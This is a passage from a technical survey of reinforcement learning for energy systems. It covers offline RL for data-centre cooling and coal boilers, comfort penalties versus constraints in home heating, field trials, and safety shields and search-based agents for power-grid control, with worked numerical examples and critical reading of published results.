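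Learning from logs can go wrong because the maximum in the Q-learning target described earlier, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), includes untried actions. Suppose a data centre's logs contain only fan speeds of 70% and 80%, and the network correctly values them at 50 and 48 in some state. It also estimates a value for 40%, which nobody has tried. With no data to correct it, this estimate happens to be 60, although the servers would overheat at that speed. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the target for the previous step becomes 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4, when it should be 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. The error then spreads to earlier steps, the next of which gets a target of 60.8. An agent learning on the plant would eventually try 40%, overheat a few servers and correct its estimate, but the offline agent doesn't try that speed until after deployment.

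BCOOLER avoids part of this problem because its training targets are the energy use and temperatures that followed each recorded action, and don't include estimated values of later actions. It still needs the penalty for disagreement because it has to predict the results of untried actions when choosing between candidates.

Most offline methods either keep the policy close to the recorded actions or lower the estimated value of unfamiliar ones. As with the trusted policies described earlier, this caution limits how much the agent can improve on the old controller. The agent can also try new actions in a simulator, with the weaknesses described in the previous section. Penn State's *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers* describes an RL system built around a digital twin, a simulator matched to a particular facility. The 25% in the title is a projected saving.

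### Advice for coal boilers

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports an early industrial use of offline RL, at four coal-fired power stations in China. Mills grind the coal, and fans blow it with air into the boiler's furnace through 20 to 48 openings. Operators adjust the fuel, air and water to burn the coal completely while keeping pressure, temperature and pollution within limits.

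DeepThermal learned from one or two years of records covering more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls. Its reward weighted combustion efficiency at 0.8 and lower nitrogen oxide emissions at 0.2, while a separate estimate covered violations of the safety limits. The agent trained on both the real records and a learned simulator. Two filters limited the effect of the simulator's errors. The first added small random changes to the simulator's input and discarded the prediction if the output changed a lot. The second reduced the reward for simulated situations that were unlike the records.

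The policy recommended settings, and human operators adjusted the boilers accordingly in tests lasting 60 to 90 minutes. At the Nanning power station, efficiency rose by at most 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48% at three levels of output. Gains of this size are worthwhile, since a 0.5% improvement at a 600-megawatt unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But these figures are the largest increases over the starting value in each test, and there was no parallel period in which operators worked without the advice. The tests were also too short to show whether the gains last or whether the new settings affect the boiler's condition.

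### Offline control of server rooms

A later offline policy controlled live equipment without an operator carrying out each step. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China that host a large video-sharing website. Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units, and the policy sets the fan speed and cold-water valve of each every five minutes. It learned from 15 to 20 months of records, or 140,000 to 180,000 samples per room, which is few for a problem with about 100 measurements and settings.

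The reward penalises the cube of each fan's speed because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed. If one fan runs at full speed and another at 60%, together they use 1 + 0.216 = 1.216 times the power of one fan at full speed. Running both at 80% gives the same total speed but uses 1.024 times that power, or 16% less. A policy that coordinates all the units can make such savings, whereas the existing controllers each responded only to their own sensors. Other terms penalise open valves, warm air leaving the units, and temperatures near or above the limit in the cold aisles, from which the servers draw their air.

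The researchers combined two methods to deal with unfamiliar actions. One penalises the policy for departing from the recorded actions. The other uses one network to predict how an action will change the state of the room and a second to predict the reverse change from the resulting state. The two predictions should cancel out. If they do not, the model is probably unreliable in that situation, and training steers the policy away from it. This allows the policy to depart further from the records than a simple penalty would, although the predictions can cancel out even when both are wrong. The system also averages each command with the previous four, so a change takes 20 minutes to have its full effect. This prevents abrupt movements but slows the response to a sudden rise in heat.

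The data centre's operator let the policy control four cooling units in each room at first, then six, then all of them. During 2024 the policy ran for more than 2,000 hours without a thermal safety violation, and the cold aisles stayed below their 25°C limit. The cooling units used 14% to 21% less energy per unit of server energy than under the existing controllers.

This saving does not include the chillers and towers that supply the cold water. Before the change, the units used about 4% to 6% as much energy as the servers, so the largest reductions came to roughly 1% of the servers' consumption. The policy ran the fans more slowly and opened the valves slightly wider, which could have moved some of the work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the speed of the chilled-water pumps or the temperature of the incoming water after the policy took over.

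Another weakness is that the largest reductions, 20% and 21%, come from comparing the policy's runs in October and November with the old controllers' runs in May. Server loads were similar, but other conditions may not have been. The best evidence from the data centre probably comes from two consecutive 14-day runs in June and July with four units under control, in which the policy used less energy than the old controllers at every level of server load. However, these runs did not alternate between controllers from day to day, as BCOOLER's trials did.

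The operator would not allow tests of rival algorithms on its servers, so the researchers built a small room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They ran each method for six hours at three levels of load, with a stricter limit of 22°C. Zhan and colleagues' method stayed within the limit throughout. Two others saved energy but let the room get too warm. One of them was conservative Q-learning, a standard offline method that lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions to avoid this kind of error.

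## Heating a building: comfort as a penalty or as a limit

A server room's temperature limit protects equipment, so a controller that exceeds it has failed. The limits of comfort at home are less sharp. Most people would accept a bedroom one degree too cold for an hour if it saved enough money, but few would accept one ten degrees too cold all night. The designer of a heating controller therefore has to decide whether the agent may give up some comfort to save energy or must treat comfort as a limit.

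### Two versions of the same aim

The soft form combines both aims in one sum. The controller minimises

energy + w × discomfort

where the weight w is the amount of energy worth spending to avoid one unit of discomfort. A convenient unit is the degree-hour, which is one hour spent one degree outside the comfort range, or half an hour at two degrees. The hard form minimises energy alone, subject to discomfort being zero. The next table compares two invented heating schedules for a cold night.

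| Schedule | Energy (kWh) | Discomfort (degree-hours) | Total at w = 1 | Total at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the heating down overnight | 20 | 6 | 26 | 32 |
| Heat all night | 26 | 1 | 27 | 28 |

At w = 1 the controller turns the heating down, and at w = 2 it heats all night. The ranking reverses at w = 1.2, where the penalty for 5 degree-hours of discomfort equals the extra 6 kWh needed to avoid them. A designer who picks a w on the wrong side of 1.2 makes a misweighting error like those described earlier.

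Neither schedule satisfies the hard form, because both leave some discomfort. If the designer relaxed the limit to 1 degree-hour, the controller would have to heat all night, even if that took 60 kWh. Under the soft form with w = 2, it would turn the heating down rather than use that much energy. The hard form doesn't require the designer to choose w, but it puts no limit on energy use. It can also be impossible to satisfy, since a house that starts the day at 15°C cannot become comfortable immediately.

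Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, give a common version of the soft reward:

r = −(1 − ω) × λ₁ × power − ω × λ₂ × distance from the comfort range

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ bring power and temperature to a similar scale. Only the ratio ωλ₂ / ((1 − ω)λ₁) affects which policy is best, so a published value of ω is hard to interpret without the constants.

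### A limit that an agent can learn

Standard RL maximises a single sum of rewards, which has no place for a separate limit. A constrained MDP adds a second number to each step, the constraint cost c, and a bound d on its total:

maximise the expected sum of rewards, subject to an expected sum of c of at most d

Lagrangian methods turn this back into an ordinary problem with the reward r − λc. The multiplier λ does the same job as w, but the training program adjusts it:

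λ ← λ + η × (estimated discomfort − d)

The program also keeps λ between zero and a ceiling. Suppose d is 5 degree-hours and the step size η is 0.1. If the agent's estimated discomfort is 8, λ rises by 0.3, which penalizes discomfort more heavily. If the estimate drops to 3, λ falls by 0.2. When the method works, λ settles at a value that keeps discomfort at about 5. The designer therefore chooses how much discomfort is acceptable instead of how heavily to penalize it.

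Such a bound applies to an average, so it does not protect every hour. A policy that causes no discomfort in nine fortnights and 50 degree-hours in a freezing tenth still meets the bound of 5. The sum also counts one hour at ten degrees too cold the same as ten hours at one degree too cold. Discounting weakens the protection further. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 15-minute step, discomfort a day ahead counts for 38% of its size and discomfort a week ahead for 0.1%.

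Setting d to zero would solve this in principle, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are all zero. But this works only if the agent can keep costs at zero. BCOOLER's filter rejected actions individually at each step, although it depends on accurate predictions.

### One house and twelve weights

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, tested comfort as a penalty and as a limit, with both RL and MPC. Their simulated house in Brussels has 192 m² of floor area, a 15 kW heat pump, floor heating and no cooling. A family of five is out from about 7:00 to 20:00 on weekdays. Every 15 minutes, the controller sets the heat pump's compressor anywhere between off and full power. The comfort range is centred on 22.5°C and extends 0.5 to 3 degrees either side when the family is at home, depending on the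 test, and 3 to 10 degrees otherwise.

For the soft form, they trained two actor-critic algorithms, SAC and DDPG, at each of twelve weights from 0.02 to 2, and ran MPC at the same weights. Because of how they scaled energy, w = 1 counts a degree-hour in this house as equal to 4 kWh, so the weights range from 0.08 to 8 kWh per degree-hour. For the hard form, they gave MPC a weight of 1,000 and trained Lagrangian versions of SAC and DDPG with d = 0 and λ capped at 100.

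They chose ten 14-day periods in advance, tuned the algorithms on five and kept five for testing. The results below are averages over the three test periods outside summer, and each RL result is also averaged over five training runs. Energy is in kWh per square metre and discomfort in degree-hours.

| Algorithm | Soft (w = 2): energy | Soft: discomfort | Hard: energy | Hard: discomfort | Extra energy |
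|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 2.16 | 6.5 | 2.30 | 4.3 | 7% |
| SAC | 2.11 | 13.1 | 2.81 | 7.5 | 33% |
| DDPG | 2.13 | 14.3 | 2.76 | 12.7 | 30% |

At w = 2, the largest of the twelve weights, the three algorithms' energy use differed by at most 2%, while switching from the soft to the hard form raised it by 7% to 33%. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affect energy use more than the algorithm does.

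The effect of the weight is most obvious at low values, where never heating earns the highest reward. Leaving the house unheated produced 2,390 degree-hours of discomfort per two-week period, an average of 7 degrees outside the comfort range. MPC did not heat the house at w = 0.07 but had begun to by w = 0.11. By w = 0.375, discomfort under MPC had fallen to about 14 degree-hours.

Improving comfort also took much more energy as the weight rose. Between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one more degree-hour took at most 0.6 kWh for the whole house. Between w = 2 and the hard form, it took about 13 kWh with MPC, 25 with SAC and 75 with DDPG.

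The RL figures for the hard form depend heavily on the ceiling for λ. Some discomfort is unavoidable because the house can start a test outside the comfort range, and with d = 0, λ can only rise. It reached 100 in all ten training runs. The Lagrangian agents had in effect become soft agents with a penalty of 400 kWh per degree-hour, and a lower ceiling would probably have produced a smaller gap. Liebeskind and colleagues acknowledge this dependence.

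The conclusion about algorithms is also less convincing when the designer demands nearly perfect comfort. Ordinary SAC with a fixed weight of 100 used 3.10 kWh per square metre, 35% more than hard MPC, for only slightly less discomfort (3.8 against 4.3 degree-hours). Raising MPC's weight from 100 to 1,000 changed its energy use by only 0.7%, so the different weights do not explain this. MPC did have better information, because it estimated the hidden temperatures of the floor and walls and received forecasts of the heat from people and appliances. Even at w = 2, where energy use was almost equal, the RL agents caused twice as much discomfort as MPC.

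### How designers choose the weight

Designers mostly choose the weight on comfort by trying several values and keeping one that looks reasonable. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Togashi, which covered 79 studies of RL for heating and cooling and found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial, though some may come from the same study. Designers who work this way judge each policy by an unwritten standard of acceptable comfort. A weight that works well in their simulator may work poorly in a building that loses heat faster.

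Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues make the weight depend on the outdoor temperature, so the trade-off can differ between mild and severe weather. Somebody still has to choose how the weight changes with temperature.

Liebeskind and colleagues ran 128 tuning trials for every algorithm at every weight, and less thorough tuning may make the choice of algorithm matter more. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) trained SAC and PPO on eight simulated houses in Morocco, with the same form of reward. SAC used 27.6% less energy than a rule-based controller, but at least one house was outside the comfort range of 20–26°C in 37.8% of time steps. PPO saved only 2.4%, but had a house outside the range in just 15.4% of time steps. The rule-based controller used the most energy and had the highest share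 of time steps outside the range, 46.6%, which suggests that it was an easy baseline.

Ziadi and colleagues also tried to certify that a policy would never let the temperature leave the comfort range. Their method estimates how far the next temperature could be from the nearest one in the simulated records. If every recorded temperature is at least that far inside the range, nearby states should be safe too. To get a policy smooth enough for this, they had to retrain PPO with a weight of 0.01 on energy and 0.99 on comfort, so the certified policy is not the one that achieved the 2.4% saving.

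The required distance from the temperature limits was about 1°C, so every recorded temperature had to be between 21 and 25°C. As evidence, the paper reports that temperatures stayed between 20 and 26°C, which is a weaker condition. The certificate also relies on sensitivities estimated from the simulator, so it would not necessarily hold in a real house.

### A trial in an occupied house

Manjavacas and colleagues cite findings that an agent needs 20 to 50 days to learn an acceptable policy for a building, so most designers train in simulators. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) counted only 43 days of peer-reviewed tests of RL in real homes before their own.

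Model predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning (RL) each ran the heating for a month in a 1920s house in Indiana with a heat pump and electric backup heating. Both controllers used the same simple model of the house's heat flows and sent a new setpoint to the thermostat every hour. The occupants wanted 18°C from midnight to 6:00 and 20°C otherwise. The MPC controller kept its model fixed. The RL agent first learned to imitate the existing controller, then used new data to update its model and the cost terms it used for planning, normally once a day.

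| Measure | Ordinary thermostat | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature (95% interval) | – | 18.1% (4.4–30.9) | 20.9% (2.6–38.3) |
| Energy saved, also adjusted for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% (7.3–15.2) | 8.0% (4.1–11.9) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9°C | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

RL's lead in the first row is well within the uncertainty, and much of its saving came from keeping the house cooler. After adjustment for indoor temperature, MPC saved more, but this difference isn't statistically significant either. Each controller had only 23 usable days, and MPC ran in early 2023 while RL ran in early 2025. The trial is good evidence that both can save energy in this house, but it doesn't establish which is better.

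The cool house is surprising because the reward penalized discomfort heavily. Mulayim and colleagues set the penalty by hand at $3 per degree-hour, enough to buy 20 kWh at their electricity price. But the penalty affected the agent only by gradually changing its planning costs, most of which had not settled when the month ended. The agent's model had also drifted so far that it treated sunshine as cooling the house. A penalty that would keep the house warm after complete training can evidently leave it cold in the first weeks.

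The occupants reported discomfort three times under RL. The first report came on the second day, when the house got cold before the agent had adapted. The other two came when the house was at 18°C, the temperature the occupants had requested for that time. The reward would have recorded no discomfort in those two cases, because it measured distance from the schedule, not how the occupants felt. The researchers also set a hard limit outside the reward that blocked any setpoint below 17°C under either controller.

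RL may have a clearer advantage in labour. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up another house would take six engineer-days with RL and nine with MPC. Even one engineer-day could cost more than $1,000, or several years of energy savings in a typical home, so neither method is cheap enough yet for ordinary houses.

The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice between RL and MPC. In a commercial test building at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* compared an RL controller with a published set of good control rules and with conventional control. In field tests, RL saved 66% of the energy used by conventional control, and the published rules saved 45%. In full-year simulations, the savings were 54% and 42%. An owner who replaced conventional control with RL might credit RL with the whole 54%, although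 better rules alone would have achieved most of it.

### Heat from the next room

A trial can also overstate savings by measuring too small an area. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) draws on an earlier review of field demonstrations of MPC and RL. Of the review's 80 papers on commercial buildings, 34 described control of a whole building. None of the other 46 explicitly accounted for heat from neighbouring rooms when reporting savings.

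The simulated example is a building in Indiana during five cold days, with an advanced controller in one quarter of the floor area. Letting that quarter get cooler reduced its heating cost from $10.17 to $8.34, an apparent saving of $1.83. But heat flowed into it through the inner walls from the rest of the building, where the heating cost rose by $1.21. The true saving was $0.62, or 1.5% of the building's heating cost.

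When energy prices change slowly and are the same throughout the building, the exaggeration relative to the true saving is

heat flow per degree to the neighbouring rooms ÷ heat flow per degree to the outdoors

In this building the ratio is 90/45 = 2, so the true saving is about a third of the apparent one. For a room with no outside walls, the true saving is zero. An RL agent rewarded only for cutting its own room's energy use would have an incentive to let the neighbours' radiators heat the room. The error comes from measuring only one room, and a meter for the whole building would correct it.

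### Effects on the air outside

A building also exchanges heat with the street, which its meters don't record. Yu, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling*, simulated RL control of buildings in five cities. Every half hour, the agent set the ventilation rate and the temperatures at which heating and cooling switch on. The reward weighted energy at 0.1 and thermal comfort at 0.9. They then placed the trained agent in an urban climate model, in which heat flows both ways between the buildings and the outside air.

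| City | Change in average indoor temperature (°C) | Change in average outdoor temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| London | +2.37 | +0.08 |
| New York | +1.14 | +0.03 |
| Beijing | +2.62 | +0.09 |
| Hong Kong | −0.77 | 0.00 |
| Singapore | −3.82 | −0.06 |

These changes are relative to the model's default control, which was not designed for comfort. It let buildings in New York and Beijing cool to 12°C before heating them, and it never switched on air conditioning in London or Singapore. Much of the outdoor warming therefore comes from heating buildings more, and a conventional thermostat with the same settings would probably have a similar effect. In London and New York, the default control would score higher than the trained agent if energy had a weight above about 0.5.

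The slight cooling in Singapore is harder to explain, since air conditioners release heat into the street. Yu and colleagues suggest that cooler buildings had cooler outside walls, and that this effect outweighed the waste heat. They caution that the model adds waste heat directly to the road surface, which may distort its air temperature. The model also leaves out any effect of the city on the wider atmosphere.

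The outdoor temperature changes are all below 0.1°C, and one building's share would be far too small to measure. But the reward doesn't include them, so an agent would act the same way even if they were much larger. Adding outdoor temperature to the reward would not have changed the policy, because the agent's actions had no effect on the outdoor air in the training simulator. The designers would also have needed to train the agent in a simulator that includes this effect.

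## Keeping a power grid within its limits

Opening a single switch on a power grid immediately changes the flow on other lines, some of them far away, and a mistake can black out a region. A penalty that keeps the average overload low is therefore not enough, so several researchers have instead added a safety shield, a separate check that blocks any action predicted to break a limit.

### How an overload spreads

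Electricity divides among all the available paths in a grid according to their electrical properties, so an operator cannot send it down a chosen line. Two identical lines side by side, for example, carry half each. Every line has a thermal limit, above which the metal overheats and the line sags, which can endanger trees, roads and people below. If a line stays overloaded, protection equipment disconnects it, and its power shifts to the remaining lines.

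Suppose three identical lines with limits of 100 units carry 70 each into a city. If lightning disconnects one, the other two have to carry 105 each. That is only 5% over the limit, but if nobody acts, protective equipment will eventually disconnect them too, and the city will lose power in what engineers call a cascading failure.

*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) describes the remedies available to dispatchers, the engineers who run the French transmission system for its operator, RTE. They can change how lines connect, which redirects the flow, or pay a producer to change its output (redispatching). Switching costs little, but the number of possible layouts is enormous. If a total of six lines and generators meet at a substation with two busbars (the metal bars that join them), there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign them. Swapping the two busbars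 makes no electrical difference, so this one substation has 32 different layouts.

### Grid2Op and the competitions

An RL agent cannot learn by trial and error on a national grid. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) describes the competitions that RTE started for this reason, a series named Learning to Run a Power Network. Competing agents operate simulated grids in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that usually advances in five-minute steps.

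At each step, the agent observes the flow on every line, the production and consumption at every point, and which lines are out of service. It does not know future demand. The most important measurement is a line's loading, which Grid2Op defines as the line's current divided by its thermal limit, so a loading above 1 is an overload. The agent can disconnect or reconnect a line, move equipment between busbars, or redispatch generators. Some versions also let it control batteries and reduce wind or solar output.

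Grid2Op then calculates the new flows and simulates the protection equipment. Under Grid2Op's default *Parameters*, a line disconnects after two steps above its limit, or immediately if the overload exceeds a higher threshold. The program recalculates the flows without that line and rechecks the others, so several lines can fail within one five-minute step. An episode ends early if any consumer loses supply or if the simulator finds no physically possible solution.

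Reinforcement learning has managed small grids successfully. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020), Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues trained an agent on a single scenario of a grid with 14 buses, or connection points. The agent then operated that grid successfully in 965 of 1,000 week-long scenarios.

The 2020 competition at the NeurIPS conference was much harder. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes grids taken from a standard 118-bus test system, with more than 70,000 possible switching actions. In one track, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. The other track changed the share of renewable generation. Teams chose their own training rewards, and the winning team, from Baidu, simply rewarded its agent for keeping the grid running.

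The organisers used a separate score, averaged over 24 week-long scenarios. Doing nothing scored 0, completing a scenario scored 80, and reducing operating costs could add up to 20, though no entrant earned any of those 20 points. Baidu's agent scored 59.26 in the first track, against the opponent, and 51.06 in the second, with the changed generation mix. A rule-based program that simulated about 200 selected actions came second in the second track with 49.32, so RL had only a small advantage there.

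All of the top ten teams in each track simulated candidate actions before choosing one. This evidently helped, but it did not prevent every blackout. Nine of the 24 scenarios with an opponent were not completed by any agent.

### A shield between the policy and the grid

A safety shield turns this kind of check into a fixed rule:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. A fast simulator predicts the loading of every line after that action.
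3. If every loading is within the limit, the controller carries out the action.
4. Otherwise, the controller rejects it and uses a fallback, such as doing nothing.

Suppose two identical parallel lines carry 60 units each and have limits of 100. The policy selects an action that opens one of them, perhaps because this helped in a similar situation during training. The simulator predicts that the other line would then carry all 120 units, a loading of 1.2, so the shield blocks the action. The controller does nothing instead, and both lines stay at a loading of 0.6. A constrained MDP would limit only the expected total of such overloads, so it could still allow this one.

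Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield that predicts the loading one step after each action. If the predicted loading is above 0.98, the shield replaces the action with no action. Malik trained policies with PPO on the 14-bus grid and ran each test for at most 200 steps, or just under 17 hours. In the stress tests, a line was out of service from the start.

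The proposed controller adds a hierarchy in which the policy chooses an abstract action and a lower layer determines whether to carry it out. According to the preprint's appendix, the only abstract actions are doing nothing and disconnecting one line.

| Condition and controller | Steps survived (of 200) | Average peak loading | Rejected actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: RL, no shield | 164.3 | 0.92 | – |
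| Ordinary: RL with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Ordinary: random actions with shield | 102.1 | 0.96 | Not reported |
| Outage: RL, no shield | 50.4 | 1.21 | – |
| Outage: RL with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Outage: hierarchical RL with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield clearly helped after an outage, when it kept the grid running three times as long as ordinary RL did. But the results are averages over only 20 to 30 episodes, and the preprint is rough. It still contains a drafting note about replacing two figures, and its main text describes a different fallback, a search for the nearest safe action.

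### Why the policy still matters

Malik claims that the shield makes safety "independent of policy quality or training distribution". This is true in the narrow sense that the shield blocks any action for which the simulator predicts an overload, whichever policy chose it, but the results contradict any broader reading. In ordinary conditions, the shielded grid survived for 188 steps with a trained policy and 102 with random actions. After an outage, peak loading under shielded RL averaged 1.14, well above the shield's limit.

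One reason is that the policy determines which situations the shield has to handle. Suppose three identical lines each carry 30 units and have a limit of 100. The policy proposes opening one line, which would leave 45 units on each of the others, and the shield approves. The policy then opens a second line, and the last one carries 90, still within its limit. If demand then rises by 15%, that line carries 103.5, and doing nothing leaves it overloaded. Under a policy that had left all three lines in service, each would carry only 34.5. Both policies passed every check, but the first left too little spare capacity for the rise in demand.

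A longer look-ahead could have caught the second action if the forecast had included the rise in demand. Malik recognises this limitation and suggests predicting several steps ahead.

In the two-line example, doing nothing keeps both lines at 60, but if a storm then disconnects one, the other still has to carry 120. Grid operators normally plan for the loss of any single line. A shield could do the same by simulating each proposed action once with every line working and once with each line disconnected. For a grid with 59 lines, that means up to 60 simulations per action instead of one.

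There may also be no safe action. If demand in the two-line example grows to 220, each line carries 110. Doing nothing leaves both overloaded, and opening one would put 220 on the other. The operator needs to change generation or cut demand, but Malik's list of abstract actions includes neither. BCOOLER, the cooling controller described earlier, also sometimes had no permitted action, but it could return the plant to its old rules. On a grid, the protection equipment may disconnect the lines before anyone finds a remedy.

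Finally, the shield depends on its simulator being accurate. Suppose the two lines carry 52 units each and the simulator underestimates every flow by 10%. It predicts 93.6 on the remaining line if the other opens, so the shield allows the action, but the true flow would be 104. Malik's tests avoided most such errors because the shield used Grid2Op's own simulator to protect a Grid2Op grid and received what Grid2Op calls a complete observation, which has no measurement noise. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, warn that differences between a model and the real system can invalidate a theoretical guarantee.

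The simulation leaves out some dangers. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes existing learned controllers as solving steady-state problems, which concern the flows after the grid has settled. A shield that also used a steady-state model would miss a dangerous voltage swing in the seconds after a switch opens. An attacker who falsified the measurements could also mislead both the policy and the shield if they relied on the same data.

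### Learning which actions are risky

Simulating one proposed action is quick, but simulating tens of thousands to find the best one takes longer. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, trained a neural network to predict the highest line loading after any action. Their agent acts only when a loading crosses a warning threshold. It keeps the actions with the lowest predicted loadings, 512 on the two larger grids, and chooses among them with probabilities proportional to

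exp(policy's score − β × predicted loading / τ)

where β and τ set how strongly the prediction affects the choice. This preference for actions that look safe is the "prior" in the title. With β/τ = 10, an action with a predicted loading of 0.9 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as one at 1.1, if the policy scores them equally. Unlike a shield, this method can still choose the risky one.

Dogoulis and Cordy tested the agent on three grids. For each grid, they ran five week-long episodes that had not been used in training. The table gives the average number of steps survived, out of 2,017.

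| Grid | Possible actions | PPO alone | PPO with learned prior | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 209 | 1,679 | 2,017 | 2,017 (simulates every action) |
| 36 substations | 66,978 | 1,391 | 1,774 | Simulates every action; earned 6% more reward |
| 118 buses | 73,357 | 113 | 435 | 718 (LJN) |

The largest grid was by far the hardest. An opponent could disconnect up to three lines at each step, and wind and solar supplied a larger share of the power. The agent survived for about 36 hours of the week on average, compared with about 60 hours for a version of LJN that could only switch lines and equipment. LJN is a publicly available agent adapted from the winning entry in a 2023 competition, and it uses safety rules and a list of actions prepared for that grid. The new agent could also make only one change at a time, although the benchmark allows several, which probably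 explains part of the gap.

The learned prior's main advantage is speed. On the middle grid, the agent took 0.9 milliseconds per step, while simulating every action took 184. But an operator with five minutes to decide would hardly notice the difference, and the slower method performed better. Speed matters more during training, when an agent makes millions of decisions, and on real networks with thousands of nodes.

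### Searching several steps ahead

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) address the short look-ahead instead in *Learning to Run Power Networks*. Their controller adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go using a neural network and tree search. When a line's loading exceeds 0.98, the controller simulates up to 250 continuations, concentrating on the promising ones, and picks the action whose branch keeps the grid running longest. Fixed rules reconnect lines and restore the usual layout when the grid is under less stress.

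Zetto and colleagues used only the 14-bus grid, in scenarios lasting four weeks, or 8,064 steps.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Share of the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deep Q-learning | 89 | 1.1% |
| No action | 847 | 10.5% |
| PPO, switching only | 3,250 | 40.3% |
| Tuned PPO with supporting rules | 7,403 | 91.8% |
| AlphaZero, original reward | 7,486 | 92.8% |
| AlphaZero, survival reward | 7,937 | 98.4% |

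Deep Q-learning was much worse than doing nothing, because most changes to a working grid make it less stable. The results for tuned PPO and AlphaZero are probably somewhat optimistic, because they are the best points reached during training, averaged over four runs.

The simplest reward worked best. It gave the agent 1 for each step in which the grid kept running and 0 for a failure or an illegal action. With a reward that combined four weighted terms, covering costs, overloads, spare capacity and distance from the usual layout, the agent reached only 4,484 steps. Zetto and colleagues suggest that such terms draw the search away from survival. However, the survival reward gives the agent no reason to avoid unnecessary switching or energy losses.

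AlphaZero needed about 40 million training steps, compared with roughly 100,000 for tuned PPO. A version that searched without learned guidance still survived for 7,220 steps. Zetto and colleagues therefore ask whether success in grid control comes more from search and engineering rules than from the learned policy. The rule-based program that nearly won a track of the 2020 competition supports this possibility.

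### Ordinary days, outages and unfamiliar grids

These three studies used different grids and episode lengths, so their survival figures are not directly comparable. The next table lists the conditions each tested.

| Study | Ordinary conditions | Forced outages | Grid not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik | 188 of 200 steps (RL with shield) | 200 of 200 (hierarchical RL with shield) | 200 of 200, with or without the shield |
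| Dogoulis and Cordy | 2,017 of 2,017 on the small grid; 1,774 on the middle one | 435 of 2,017 on the largest grid | Not tested |
| Zetto and colleagues | 7,937 of 8,064 | Not tested | Not tested |

The two seemingly contradictory results for forced outages come from different tests. Malik's test involved one initial outage on a small grid, while Dogoulis and Cordy's used an opponent that kept attacking a large grid for a week. The second is closer to the kind of test needed to support a safety claim.

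Malik's test on a larger, unfamiliar grid was too easy to show that the shield or the hierarchy helps there. All four versions of the controller survived all 200 steps, including the ordinary policy without a shield, whose average peak loading was 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full system. Malik does not report how long the grid would have survived without a controller. Zetto and colleagues found that the 14-bus grid lasts 847 steps on average without one, more than four times the length of Malik's tests.

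Malik also does not explain how a policy trained on a small grid handles a larger one with more lines, when an ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. The preprint lists 59 lines for the larger grid in one place and 118 buses in another, but 59 lines can connect at most 60 buses.

Smaller changes have already caused failures. In the 2020 competition, one track kept the same grid but changed the generation mix, and there were seven scenarios that no agent completed. All seven had about 27% or 32% renewable generation, while the training data covered 10% to 30%. Agents also rely on lists of useful actions that apply to only one grid. Dogoulis and Cordy note that using LJN on another grid would require generating a new list, which would take a huge amount of computation. A shield is easier to transfer because it can use a simulator of the new grid, but the policy may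 then propose so many unsuitable actions that the controller mostly does nothing.

### From demonstration to control room

No public report describes a transmission operator that lets an RL agent switch lines without human approval. Su and colleagues found that safe RL has rarely run on real energy systems, and then mainly in low-risk settings such as buildings. Marot and colleagues expect RL agents to assist human operators rather than control the grid autonomously.

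Swissgrid (2026), which runs the Swiss transmission grid, uses AI to deploy control energy, the reserve power that keeps generation equal to consumption. The company says this is now completely automatic, while an operator keeps an overview of the grid. But balancing is a different task from switching lines, and Swissgrid does not say that the system uses RL.

The published RL systems for switching are demonstrations. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) presents a web application that recommends sequences of actions on a simulated grid. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a system that adds redispatching and shows operators the predicted effect of each option. The system can also prepare several plans for the next day, which gives people more time to check them than they would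 have during a live overload.

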